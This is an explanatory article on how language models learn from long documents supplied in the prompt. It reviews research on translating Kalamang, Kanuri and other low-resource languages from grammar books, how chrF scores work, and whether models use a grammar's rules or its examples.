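# Learning what was left out of training from long documents in the prompt

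## How a language model can use what it was never trained on

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a new task using material in its prompt, with no change to the model itself. The material can be as little as two worked examples or as much as a 500-page grammar of a language that hardly appears in writing. People rely on this ability when they paste in a new product manual or a company's private records. It also matters to developers who keep a hazardous subject out of a model's training, because the model may still learn the subject from a document in its prompt.

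### Weights and context

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers build one mainly through pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token, usually a word or part of a word, across a very large collection of documents. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters. After each round of predictions, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, so that its predictions improve slightly. A large model has many billions of weights. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of data, which changes the weights again. After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

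The context is everything the model receives when someone uses it, including instructions, the conversation so far, pasted documents and pages fetched by a search tool. Its maximum length is the context window. The largest current Claude models hold up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made in-context learning widely known using GPT-3, an OpenAI model with room for only 2,048 tokens. That was enough for roughly 10 to 100 short examples, but far too few for a book. GPT-3 could still use a word it had never seen. Given a definition of the made-up verb "screeg", it wrote a sentence with the past tense "screeghed", which was awkward but recognisably right.

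Knowledge in a model's weights builds up over many exposures and mixes with everything else the model has learned, while knowledge in the context is available word for word but only until the conversation ends. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, using invented words so that pretraining could not supply the answers. They gave four small models, of roughly one to eight billion parameters, 50 examples each, either in the context or through brief extra training on them. With the examples in the context, all four models answered all 300 questions correctly. After 2 or 20 training steps instead, no model got more than 5% right, and 200 steps did not help the one model trained that long. This suggests that a little extra training is a bad substitute for having the document in the context. It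 doesn't show that weights are a poor store of facts in general, because a few hundred updates are tiny beside pretraining.

The comparison was mixed for tasks other than recalling facts. In one task, the smallest Qwen model had to compare two numbers and then add or subtract according to a learned rule. It scored 26% with context alone, 41% with brief training alone, and 64% with both.

A document in the prompt sometimes contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) cites studies in which models often ignored the supplied text in such cases. This conflict arises when a document changes one rule of a familiar game, but not when its subject is wholly unfamiliar.

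### Four demands on a reader

A language model may have the right document in its prompt and still be unable to use it. How well it can use the document depends on what the task requires, and there are four cases to distinguish.

The easiest case to picture is when the document states the answer, and the model only has to find and understand it. A traveller does the same when looking up the last train to Leeds in a timetable.

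Applying a stated rule takes more than finding it in the text. An airline's baggage page gives weight limits and charges, but not the fee for a particular passenger with two suitcases and a cello. The passenger has to pick out the rules that apply and combine them correctly.

Generalising from examples means working out a rule that nobody has written down. For example, a new clerk looks through twenty old invoices, works out how the firm numbers them, and numbers the next one. The clerk can read every invoice perfectly and still get the number wrong, because the twenty invoices may fit more than one rule.

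Other tasks require a skill that normally takes practice. Someone can know every page of a driving manual and still stall the car at the first junction, because driving consists of many small judgements that people learn by trial and error, and a manual records few of them. Writing good programs in an unfamiliar programming language, or translating fluently into a new human language, looks more like learning to drive than like reading a timetable.

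The four are in rough order of difficulty, though a long, tangled set of rules can easily be harder than a simple pattern. Most realistic tasks also use several at once. For example, to translate a sentence with a grammar and a dictionary, a reader looks up the words, applies the rules for endings, and uses examples for whatever the grammar leaves out. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built CL-bench, a test of learning from documents, instead sort their material by type: specialist knowledge, systems of rules, procedures, and data in which the model must discover a pattern. Much like the order above, their main distinction is between deducing from what a text states and inducing what it leaves unstated.

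The experiment with invented words shows how much the demand matters. The same four models that recalled every fact from the context had to work out from 50 examples that an invented word meant multiplication, and then multiply. Their scores Niu and colleagues put at between 2% and 66%. The information was in the window in both cases. (Some of the failures may be failures of arithmetic, which the score cannot tell apart from failures to spot the rule.)

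### Degrees of absence

"Never trained on" sounds like a yes-or-no property. With training collections of trillions of tokens it is almost always a matter of degree.

At one extreme, researchers use material that nobody had written down before. Dou and colleagues had experts invent some of their material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and alter real facts or documents for other parts; the rest came from niche or very recent sources. When they withheld the documents, a model solved under 1% of the tasks. The basic control in this field is to ask the same questions without the needed passage (a closed-book test) and with it (an open-book test). However, a model that fails the closed-book test may still have partial knowledge that the document helps it use. Even an invented legal system has courts and precedents, which are common topics in any large model's training data.

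Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned a task from the prompt or recognised one it had practised in training, and they thought tasks fell on a spectrum between the two. GPT-3 seemed to them to learn how to manipulate nonsense words from the prompt, but they wrote that its ability to translate clearly came from pretraining.

Models often fail to learn facts that appear only rarely in their training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Accuracy rose with the count, but depended on it less when relevant documents were supplied with the question. In the training runs reported in *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learned a fact that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall climbed between about 10 and 100 appearances. These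 rough thresholds vary with model size. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) planted tasks at chosen frequencies in the training data of models from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and the larger models learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not. A larger model may therefore know a subject that a smaller model trained on the same text does not.

Languages vary in how much they appear in training data. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) treats Kalamang, a newly documented language with a well-known translation test, as unseen in training, and Nepali and Guarani as seen but scarce.

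A developer can also leave a subject out of training on purpose. Data filtering means removing chosen documents or tokens from the training data before training a model, and a filtered model is one trained on what remains. Usually a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text, marks whatever belongs to the unwanted subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares two ways of acting on the marks, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. The developer can drop every marked document, or keep the document and deal only with the marked tokens, either by replacing them with a placeholder or by leaving them visible but never training the model to predict them.

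Neither approach removes a subject cleanly. The best token classifier that Rathi and Radford trained still disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. A more fundamental problem, which they acknowledge, is that the classifier detects text about a subject, while some of what makes a model good at the subject may come from text about something else.

The remaining case is material that leaks into the training data. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found that this was not unusual. Less than 1% of the text in supposedly English-only collections was in other languages, but the collections were so large that this could amount to hundreds of millions of tokens.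 A model's ability in a language correlated closely with the amount of that language in its training data.

Checking a training set for leaks can limit how much leaked text it might contain, but can't show that there is none. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) audits single-language training sets by running a language detector over 5,000 sampled lines from each. In the French set, 0.08% of the lines were English, from which the paper estimates roughly one megabyte of stray English in every thousand. The Swahili set had more, at 1.54%. A sample of that size is good enough for detecting a common language like English, but it would probably miss a single document containing the one fact a test depends on.

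The usual way to check whether test questions were in the training data is to search for shared runs of words, but this can mislead too. Brown and colleagues had meant to remove their test material from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. Their search for overlaps flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading tests. When they inspected these items, they found that the passages had been in the training data but the questions and answers had not. Such a test may still measure reading, but it doesn't measure whether the model can learn something new from the passage.

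### What "scale" can mean

People often say that larger models make better use of documents. "Larger" can refer to at least five different things.

One factor in how well a model learns from its prompt is the number of parameters. Brown and colleagues trained models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and found that the benefit of examples in the prompt often grew with model size. Another factor is training compute, the total calculation used in training, which rises with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Developers tend to increase these together, so experiments seldom separate their effects.

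Context length, which has grown about 500-fold since GPT-3, determines whether a whole grammar fits into the prompt. Fitting it in does not guarantee that the model will use it well, and Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that more context "isn't automatically better". A model can also reason before answering by writing out intermediate steps. This uses more computation on each question without changing the weights, though the steps take up room in the window. Finally, a developer can train a model specifically to work from supplied documents, which need not make it bigger in any other sense.

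The distinction matters for filtering because a model with more parameters or more training can learn more from the few relevant passages a filter misses, and may also be better at using documents in the prompt. If a large model trained on filtered data answers questions well when given a document, either could be the reason. Separating the two requires at least a closed-book test, in which the model answers the same questions without the document.

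### How the tests keep score

Much of the evidence comes from translation, where a good answer can take many forms. The standard score there is chrF, which Popović (2015), in *chrF*, introduced. It compares the characters of a translation with those of a reference translation made by a person, in sequences of one to six characters. Precision, P, is the share of sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of sequences in the reference that also occur in the output. Each is averaged over the six lengths, and the two then combine into what statisticians call an F-score:

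chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

In *CHRF++*, Popović (2017) chooses β = 2, which gives recall twice the weight of precision. The formula becomes 5PR / (4P + R), and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100.

Suppose the reference is "walked" and the model writes "walk". With sequences of one and two characters only, the count goes like this:

| Length | In the output | In the reference | Shared | Precision | Recall |
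|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w, a, l, k | w, a, l, k, e, d | 4 | 4/4 | 4/6 |
| 2 | wa, al, lk | wa, al, lk, ke, ed | 3 | 3/3 | 3/5 |

Average precision is 1 and average recall is about 0.633, so the score is 5 × 0.633 / (4 + 0.633), or 68.3. If the words are swapped, so that the model writes "walked" where the reference has "walk", precision and recall change places and the score rises to 89.6. Recall is weighted more heavily so that leaving something out lowers the score more than adding something does.

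A chrF score measures similarity in spelling, not the percentage of a text that is correct. Using the same sequences of one and two characters, "talk" in place of "walk" earns 70.8 despite the difference in meaning. Longer sequences penalize that error more, but chance resemblance always earns some credit. When Popović compared chrF scores with human ratings of individual sentences, the average correlation was 0.57, on translations into English and Russian only. That is respectable for an automatic score, but small differences in chrF should still be treated with caution.

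chrF++ compares single words and pairs of neighbouring words as well as character sequences, which makes it more sensitive to word order. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it is identical to the expected one. For programming, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the tests.

Suppose a developer removes the documents on a hazardous subject from the training data, and a user or a search tool later puts documents on that subject into the context. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that sufficiently capable models could learn from a few examples in the context. Does the filter still limit what the model can do, and will it continue to do so as models grow?

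## Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, in Indonesia. Almost nothing is written in it except what linguists have recorded, and it has no widely spoken close relative from which a model could have learned it indirectly. In 2022 the linguist Eline Visser published a grammar of about 500 pages. Kalamang is therefore about as close as a real language comes to being absent from training, and most of the missing knowledge is in a single book. Since 2023, researchers have used it to study how much of a language a model can learn by reading.

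### The book and the test

Visser wrote the grammar for other linguists, not for people who want to learn Kalamang. It describes the language in technical prose, with more than 1,000 example sentences, each followed by a gloss that gives the meaning or function of every piece. One example that Aycock and colleagues reprint begins "bal se sor=at na", which means "the dog ate the fish". In the gloss, "bal" is dog, "se" is a marker meaning roughly "already", "sor" is fish, "=at" is the ending that marks the object, and "na" is consume. To say that the fish ate the dog, a reader would have to look up the nouns, keep the verb at the end, and move the object ending from the fish to the dog. Examples and word pairs make up about 18,000 of the book's 99,000 words, and the rest is explanation.

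The benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), combines this grammar with a word list and 375 parallel sentences. Garrett Tanzer, Visser and three colleagues introduced it in 2023, with the Kalamang community's permission. A model receives some or all of the material in its context, then translates 50 short sentences from English into Kalamang and another 50 from Kalamang into English. For a human comparison, Tanzer learned the language from the same material, reading the grammar for more than ten hours and then translating the test sentences over several weeks with access to the parallel sentences and the internet.

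Most models in 2023 had context windows too small for the book, so Tanzer's team gave them selections. *Back to School* (Hus and Anastasopoulos, 2024) describes how, for each test sentence, a program chose dictionary entries and parallel sentences that resembled it, and passages of the grammar that shared long runs of characters with it. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best result into Kalamang was 45.8 chrF, compared with 57.0 for Tanzer's own translations.

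### The whole book in the prompt

In February 2024 Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in up to a million tokens, enough for the whole grammar. Its predecessor's limit was 32,000. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that when the model was given the grammar, it translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same content. The score in Google's technical report, which Shaw and colleagues cite, was 59.1 chrF, two points above Tanzer's and 13 above the best result with selected passages.

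*MiniMax-01* (2025), the technical report on a long-context model from the Chinese company MiniMax, gives scores for a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro on translation into Kalamang. That version scored 16.8 chrF with no material, 53.7 with half the book and 57.9 with all of it. Both book prompts also contained the 375 parallel sentences. The sentences and the first half of the book together added about 37 points, and the second half added about four more.

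For translation into English, the same report uses BLEURT, a score from a model trained to imitate human ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 32.0 with no material, 61.5 with half the book and 63.1 with all of it. Every model in the comparison scored between 30 and 34 while knowing almost nothing of the language, so scores in that range show little ability to translate. As with translation into Kalamang, the first half of the book brought a large gain and the second half a small one.

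Gemini 1.5 equaled the human learner on chrF when translating into Kalamang. Yet Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, write that models fell short of the human in both Google's study and the original one. Both statements can be true if Petty and colleagues meant translation into English, or the human ratings that Google also collected. A lead of two points on this test means very little anyway, for reasons given below.

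### Later models

The table gives chrF scores for translation from English into Kalamang. The Llama 4 scores come from Meta's *Llama 4* page, the GPT-4.1 scores from Shaw and colleagues, and the rest from *MiniMax-01*.

| Model | No material | Half the book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (later version) | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | – |
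| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 42.2 | 39.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.4 | – | 58.2 |
| *Human learner* | – | – | *57.0* |

None of the later models clearly beats Gemini 1.5. Scores rose by 13 points between 2023 and early 2024 and then stayed in the fifties, at least for the stronger models. It is unclear how much of that rise came from the longer context window. GPT-4o reached 54.3 with half the book, a prompt of about 81,000 tokens, and the models had improved in other ways too. Nobody seems to have tested the newer models with the passages selected for the older ones, which would help separate the effects.

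The second half of the book does not reliably help either. Adding it raised scores by two to four points for the Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made no difference for MiniMax's own model, and lowered them by two to three points for Qwen-Long and both Llama 4 models. The largest drop was in Qwen-Long's translation into English, where its BLEURT score fell from 53.1 with half the book to 32.2 with all of it, barely above the 30.1 it scored with no material.

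Llama 4 offers the best comparison of window length with model size, because Meta released two models of the same generation. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page lists a window of 10 million tokens for Scout and one million for Maverick. Both models use 17 billion parameters at a time, but Maverick draws on 128 specialised sub-networks and Scout on only 16, so Maverick is much the larger model overall. Maverick beat Scout by 11 to 12 points into Kalamang and by about 10 into English. Once the book fits, the extra window seems to be worth nothing, and the larger model reads better. (Two models are not many, and they may differ in training as well.)

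Comparisons across papers need some care because "the whole book" is not always the same text. MiniMax's whole-book prompt has about 133,000 tokens. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with 484,000 tokens, and differences in tokenization alone can't explain so large a gap. *SIEVE* (2026) uses a medium-sized version of about 50,000 tokens, which includes a grammar table and many word translations.

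Eyuboglu and colleagues wanted to fit their long version of the book into a small Llama model with eight billion parameters and a window of 128,000 tokens. When a model reads a prompt, it stores a set of numbers for every token and uses them as it writes. The researchers left the model's weights unchanged and trained a much smaller set of these numbers to stand in for the book. They had the model generate questions and answers about one chunk of the book after another, then adjusted the stored numbers until the model answered as it would with the text in its prompt. When translating from Kalamang into English, the model scored 11 chrF points higher with this compressed book than when it read the first 130,000 tokens directly, but no higher than when it read a hand-picked subset of the book.

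GPT-4.1's results, from August 2025, appear to be the newest published scores for a large general-purpose model. That model is old by late 2026, so the table doesn't show how well the best current ones would do. Two papers from 2026 use Kalamang for other purposes. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* turns grammar books into artificial training data. Its best Kalamang-to-English result is 21.5 chrF++, which is 8.8 points above its starting level but still far below what large models score with the book in their context. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* trains models to make better use of grammars and dictionaries.

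### How much the scores can bear

Fifty sentences are too few to rank good models. Shaw and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by drawing new sets of sentences at random from the test set and scoring each. For GPT-4.1 with all the material, the standard deviation was 3 points, so its score of 58.2 is consistent with a true score anywhere from about 52 to 64. That range includes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both Gemini models and the human learner. (The paper's table gives GPT-4.1's score as 58.2 and its text gives 56.6, but the difference hardly matters.) Because all the models translate the same sentences, comparisons between them are a little more precise than this range suggests, but not enough to settle a gap of two points. But the rise from about 17 to the mid-fifties when a model receives the book is more than ten times the standard deviation, and it recurs in every model tested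 with and without the book.

The test sentences are also short and easy, as Aycock and colleagues object. Their more serious objection is that Tanzer, who set the human baseline, may have learned from the test sentences while translating them, whereas a model sees each one afresh. Tanzer also rated the translations for Google, despite not speaking Kalamang fluently and having to grade their own work. The human score therefore shows what one diligent beginner achieved in a few weeks. It is a useful reference point, but it doesn't show how well a person can learn Kalamang from the book, let alone how well a speaker would translate.

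Aycock and colleagues prefer chrF++ to chrF because of word order, but chrF++ can still give a high score to a translation with its words in the wrong order. Suppose the correct translation is "the dog ate the fish" and a model writes "the fish ate the dog". Ignoring spaces, as chrF normally does, the two sentences share all their single characters, 14 of 15 pairs, 12 of 14 triples, and so on down to 4 of 11 sequences of six, which gives an average chrF of 75.1. chrF++ adds single words, which all match, and pairs of words, of which three out of four match. This raises the score to 78.2, even though the model's sentence reverses who ate whom. In Kalamang, a translator could make the same mistake by putting two letters on the wrong noun.

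Petty and colleagues tested how much such scores overstate translation quality. They invented pairs of artificial languages, each with a complete grammar, so they knew the correct translation of every sentence. In every condition they tried, scores based on overlap, including chrF++, were significantly higher than the share of sentences models got exactly right. However, exact match would be a strict standard for a real language.

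### Has Kalamang leaked into training?

When Tanzer's team chose Kalamang, they could reasonably assume that models had never seen it, but that assumption gets weaker every year. Visser's grammar and a Kalamang dictionary with thousands of sentences are online, and the benchmark's popularity has spread the material further. *LongBench v2* (2024), a general test of reading long documents, reuses the Kalamang word list and sentences, and its paper prints a sample question containing a full Kalamang sentence. *SIEVE*, by contrast, leaves out sample questions to prevent leakage.

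Unusually, *MiniMax-01* reports a search of the company's own training data, which found a very small amount of Kalamang-related content. Its model had the lowest score with no Kalamang material in the prompt, 6.0, and the report suggests that rival models did better because their training data probably included Kalamang. The scores are weak evidence for this, because any string of plausible letters earns some chrF by chance, and models differ in whether they guess at all when they don't know a language. Even the highest of these scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20.2, is far below what a competent translation would score.

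The report also ranks models by how much their scores improve with the book, and MiniMax's model gains the most, 45.6 points against 41.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Measuring the gain corrects for what a model knew beforehand, but it also favors models that score poorly without the book. With the whole book, Gemini's translations still scored six points higher than those of MiniMax's model.

A model with a low closed-book score could still have partial knowledge of Kalamang that helps it use the grammar book. This is probably a minor problem for models from 2023 and early 2024, because so little Kalamang text was available. A high Kalamang score from a model released in 2026 would be hard to interpret without a search of its training data.

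### Sixteen languages

Hus and Anastasopoulos tried the method on 16 languages, since one language cannot show whether it works in general. They gave GPT-4-turbo four kinds of prompt: the request alone, the request with dictionary words, the request with words and parallel sentences, and the request with words, sentences and the whole grammar, which ran from 40,000 to 120,000 tokens. They excluded dictionaries of fewer than 100 words. The table shows the chrF++ scores for three languages that models have seen little of, and the averages for all 16.

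| | No material | Words and sentences | Words, sentences and grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Kalamang | 5.1 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| English to Dogri | 5.9 | 34.3 | 24.9 |
| English to Chuvash | 2.6 | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| *Average from English* | *19.2* | *30.3* | *26.7* |
| Kalamang to English | 11.3 | 27.6 | 34.8 |
| Dogri to English | 51.2 | 52.4 | 52.0 |
| Chuvash to English | 25.4 | 24.2 | 26.8 |
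| *Average into English* | *34.1* | *35.7* | *37.5* |

When the model translated from English, adding the grammar usually made the translations worse. Words and sentences alone gave the best result for 12 of the 16 languages, and the full set was best for only three. Results were more even for translation into English. The full set was best for six languages, but for another six any reference material made the translations worse, and the request with no reference material was best. Those six languages had plenty of text online. One was Kabuverdianu, a creole based on Portuguese, which the model already translated into English with a score of 69.3.

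The test may somewhat favour parallel example sentences over the grammar. For most of the languages, Hus and Anastasopoulos took the example and test sentences from two parts of the same collection, so the examples were closer in style to the test than the grammar was. The grammars also came from scanned books, and the scans had scrambled columns and tables that a human reader would rely on. Still, Aycock and colleagues used a cleaner Kalamang text and also found that most of the benefit came from the example sentences.

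Hus and Anastasopoulos then asked what predicts a language's score with the full set of material. The model's score with no material accounted for 64% of the variation among languages when translating from English, and 85% when translating into it. Adding four more facts about each language, such as the size of its dictionary and the length of its grammar, raised these figures to about 76% and 93%. With only 16 languages, some of that improvement will be chance. Overall, how well a model translates with the material depends heavily on how well it could translate without it. That makes Kalamang an exception among these languages, because the model could barely translate it without the material and still improved a great deal.

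Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) are more hopeful in *Speaking of Language*. They recall that a dictionary and a full grammar gave "almost usable translations" into English from Chuvash, Dogri and Kalamang, though they acknowledge later doubts about whether models really use the grammar. The table supports their recollection only for Kalamang. GPT-4-turbo scored 51.2 on Dogri to English without any reference material, and adding all of it raised the score by less than a point. For Chuvash, the gain was 1.4 points.

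### Kanuri, judged by its speakers

Unlike these studies, Shaw and colleagues asked native speakers whether the translations were good. They studied Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers, mainly in north-eastern Nigeria, but little presence online. They scanned and hand-corrected a 373-page grammar from 1981 that nobody had digitised before, so no model could have trained on it. Models may well have seen other Kanuri text, since Google Translate added the language in 2024. The grammar came to more than 300,000 tokens, and they extracted 2,001 parallel sentences from it to use without the rest of the grammar.

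They also wrote two harder tests of 1,000 sentences each, one using words from a Kanuri dictionary in everyday contexts and the other using terms from health care and humanitarian aid. Native speakers translated both sets. GPT-4.1 then translated about 100 sentences from each set twice, once with a word list and the whole grammar, and once with a word list and only the parallel sentences. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 of the everyday sentences using the grammar and dictionary. The linguist analysed each English sentence, looked up the words, found the relevant sections of the grammar and then revised the result.

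To judge fluency, Kanuri speakers compared a native speaker's translation with one by the model or the linguist, without seeing the English original, and chose the more natural one. To judge accuracy, Kanuri speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer in meaning to the original. Shaw and colleagues scaled the results so that 100 means judges could not tell the two apart and picked each half the time. A score of 35 therefore means that judges preferred the model's or linguist's version about 18 times in 100.

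| Translator and material | chrF | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Everyday sentences* | | | |
| GPT-4.1, no material | 13.6 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, grammar | 17.7 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4.1, parallel sentences | 19.2 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
| Linguist, grammar | 19.3 | 11.5 | 26.9 |
| *Humanitarian sentences* | | | |
| GPT-4.1, no material | 16.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1, grammar | 23.4 | 6.9 | 35.3 |
| GPT-4.1, parallel sentences | 24.3 | 8.8 | 35.3 |

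These results are poor. The same model that scored 58 on Kalamang scored between 18 and 24 here, and Kanuri speakers almost never found its sentences as natural as a native speaker's. Some errors destroyed the meaning. For example, a sentence advising people to keep away from anyone shouting in public came back as advice to keep someone informed who investigates where meetings are being held. But the native speaker's translations also suffered in this procedure. "Toad" came back as "salamander" from the native speaker's version and as "frog" from the model's.

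Part of the gap between the two languages' scores comes from the difficulty of the sentences. On simple sentences from a Kanuri phrasebook, GPT-4.1 scored 27 with the grammar and 33 with parallel sentences, well above its results on the two harder sets but still about 25 points below the Kalamang scores. Shaw and colleagues don't explain the rest of the gap. The Kalamang test sentences may be closer in style and vocabulary to the examples supplied with them than the Kanuri ones are to theirs. If so, the Kalamang scores overstate how well a model would translate ordinary Kalamang conversation.

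Shaw and colleagues point out that the differences between the grammar and the parallel sentences are mostly within the margin of error. More surprisingly, so are the differences between the model and the linguist. A trained person who worked through the book slowly, sentence by sentence, did no better in the speakers' judgement than a model that read it all at once. Shaw and colleagues infer that translation quality is limited largely by what a grammar can convey. This fits the experience of people who have tried to speak a language after studying only its grammar, but the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one linguist and 102 sentences.

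## Whether models follow a grammar's rules or copy its examples

A grammar book helps a translator by explaining rules and by giving example sentences with their translations. A model that writes passable Kalamang after reading one may have applied the rules, or it may have found a similar example and changed a few words. Either method raises its score. The difference matters for documents that state rules but give few examples, as most laws and many manuals do.

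### Splitting the Kalamang grammar

Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the Kalamang grammar was helping. They used the book's formatting to separate the glossed examples and word pairs from the explanations, then gave either part, or both, to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro. They pooled the benchmark's two sets of 50 sentences and had the model translate all 100 in each direction. The table gives the chrF++ scores.

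| Material in the prompt | Approximate words | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five retrieved examples per word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

For the last row, a program searched the book's examples for each word of the test sentence and supplied the five closest matches.

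Translation with the examples scored about eight points higher into Kalamang and seven points higher into English than translation with the explanations, though the examples were less than a quarter as long. Adding the explanations to the examples raised the score by 3.6 points into Kalamang and not at all into English. The retrieved examples also gave better results into Kalamang than the entire book. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that models make effective use of grammatical explanations in translation. They advise people who document rare languages to focus on collecting translated sentences if translation is the goal.

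### What the explanations were worth

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with one row of the table, where the explanations alone doubled the model's score in both directions. Something in those 81,000 words was useful.

Aycock and colleagues think the grammar's explanations helped by supplying vocabulary. A linguist explaining a rule mentions Kalamang words and says what they mean, and a model can pick these up without following the rule. To test this, they measured what share of the distinct words in the test sentences appeared in each prompt, and fitted a straight line to the scores. For translation into Kalamang, the line rises from about 14 for a prompt containing none of the words to about 51 for one containing all of them. The explanations fall on the same line as the other prompts. The word list, which contains no grammar, also scored higher than the explanations into Kalamang and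 matched them into English.

This is a good argument, but the choice of score weakens it. chrF++ mostly gives credit for the right words, even in the wrong order, so it would track vocabulary closely even if the model were also learning some grammar.

The examples also overlap with the explanations, because they carry glosses, and a gloss that labels an ending as an object marker explains a point of grammar. When Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini the book's example sentences without glosses, it scored 26.6 translating into Kalamang. With glosses it scored 33.7, within a point of its score with the whole book. The glosses made no difference when it translated into English. Some of what the model gained from the examples when translating into Kalamang may therefore have been grammar in a form it could use.

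The 3.6-point gain from adding the explanations to the examples could be due to chance. Shaw and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 3 points for 50 Kalamang sentences, which would fall to about 2 points for 100 sentences.

Chance matters much less in the Guarani results, because Gemini translated 1,012 sentences. Gemini already had some ability in Guarani. Translating into it, the model scored 26.6 with no material, 25.8 with a grammar's examples, 22.2 with the whole grammar and 19.3 with the explanations alone, which lowered its score by about seven points. Gemini was already better at Nepali, and neither the whole grammar nor either part of it changed its score for translating into Nepali by as much as a point.

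All these scores come from a 2024 Gemini model that the researchers chose partly for its price. They also tested a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The explanations raised its score for translation into Kalamang only from 2.7 to 3.3, while Gemini's had risen by almost 12 points.

### Fine-tuning, and two tests of grammar

If the useful material is in the sentences, an ordinary translation system should be able to learn from them too. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the book's example sentences. There were about 1,200 of them, and the training took an hour on a single graphics processor. The fine-tuned model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, against 34.4 for Gemini with the whole book. In the experiment with invented words, brief extra training was a poor substitute for having the material in the context.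 Here it was nearly as good, probably because NLLB had already been trained to translate and had far more examples to learn from.

The small model, NLLB, matched Gemini only when translating into Kalamang. It scored 28.6 when translating into English, while Gemini scored 34.4. With 400 more training sentences, NLLB's scores rose to 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English.

Translation may be a poor test of grammar, so the researchers tried two tasks that depend on it more directly. In the first, Gemini was given a real Kalamang sentence and a scrambled copy and had to pick the real one. Guessing gives 50%, and with no material Gemini scored between 54% and 57%. When all the words in the copy were shuffled, Gemini chose correctly 62% of the time with the explanations, 76% with the whole book and 80% with the examples. When only two neighbouring words were swapped, it scored between 62% and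 65%, whichever material it was given. On English sentences it was almost perfect.

The other task was to write the gloss for a Kalamang sentence already divided into pieces. Gemini labelled 21% of the pieces correctly when given the explanations, 40% when given the whole book and 45.4% when given the examples.

In both tasks, the best prompt combined the examples with a list of Kalamang's grammatical features from Grambank, a database that records features such as word order and noun cases in a standard form. That prompt scored 83% on the shuffled sentences and 46.1% on glossing. Aycock and colleagues take this as a sign that models can use grammar when it comes in the right form and the task calls for it. The evidence for this is weak, because the feature list added only about three percentage points on the first test and less than one on the second. A simple program that relies on how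 often each label occurs scored 44.0% on glossing, only about two points below Gemini's best result.

These tests do support the view that a grammar's explanations don't help models. Adding a linguist's explanations to the examples lowered the score on labelling the parts of a sentence (glossing) and on most of the scrambled sentences, even though such explanations should be ideal for both tasks.

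### Manchu in cipher

A long book might fail to help only because the model cannot find the relevant passage. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*. They worked on Manchu, a critically endangered language of north-eastern China that has good dictionaries and several grammars because it was once an official language of the Qing dynasty. For each sentence, a program split the words into stems and suffixes, then looked up only the dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages that applied.

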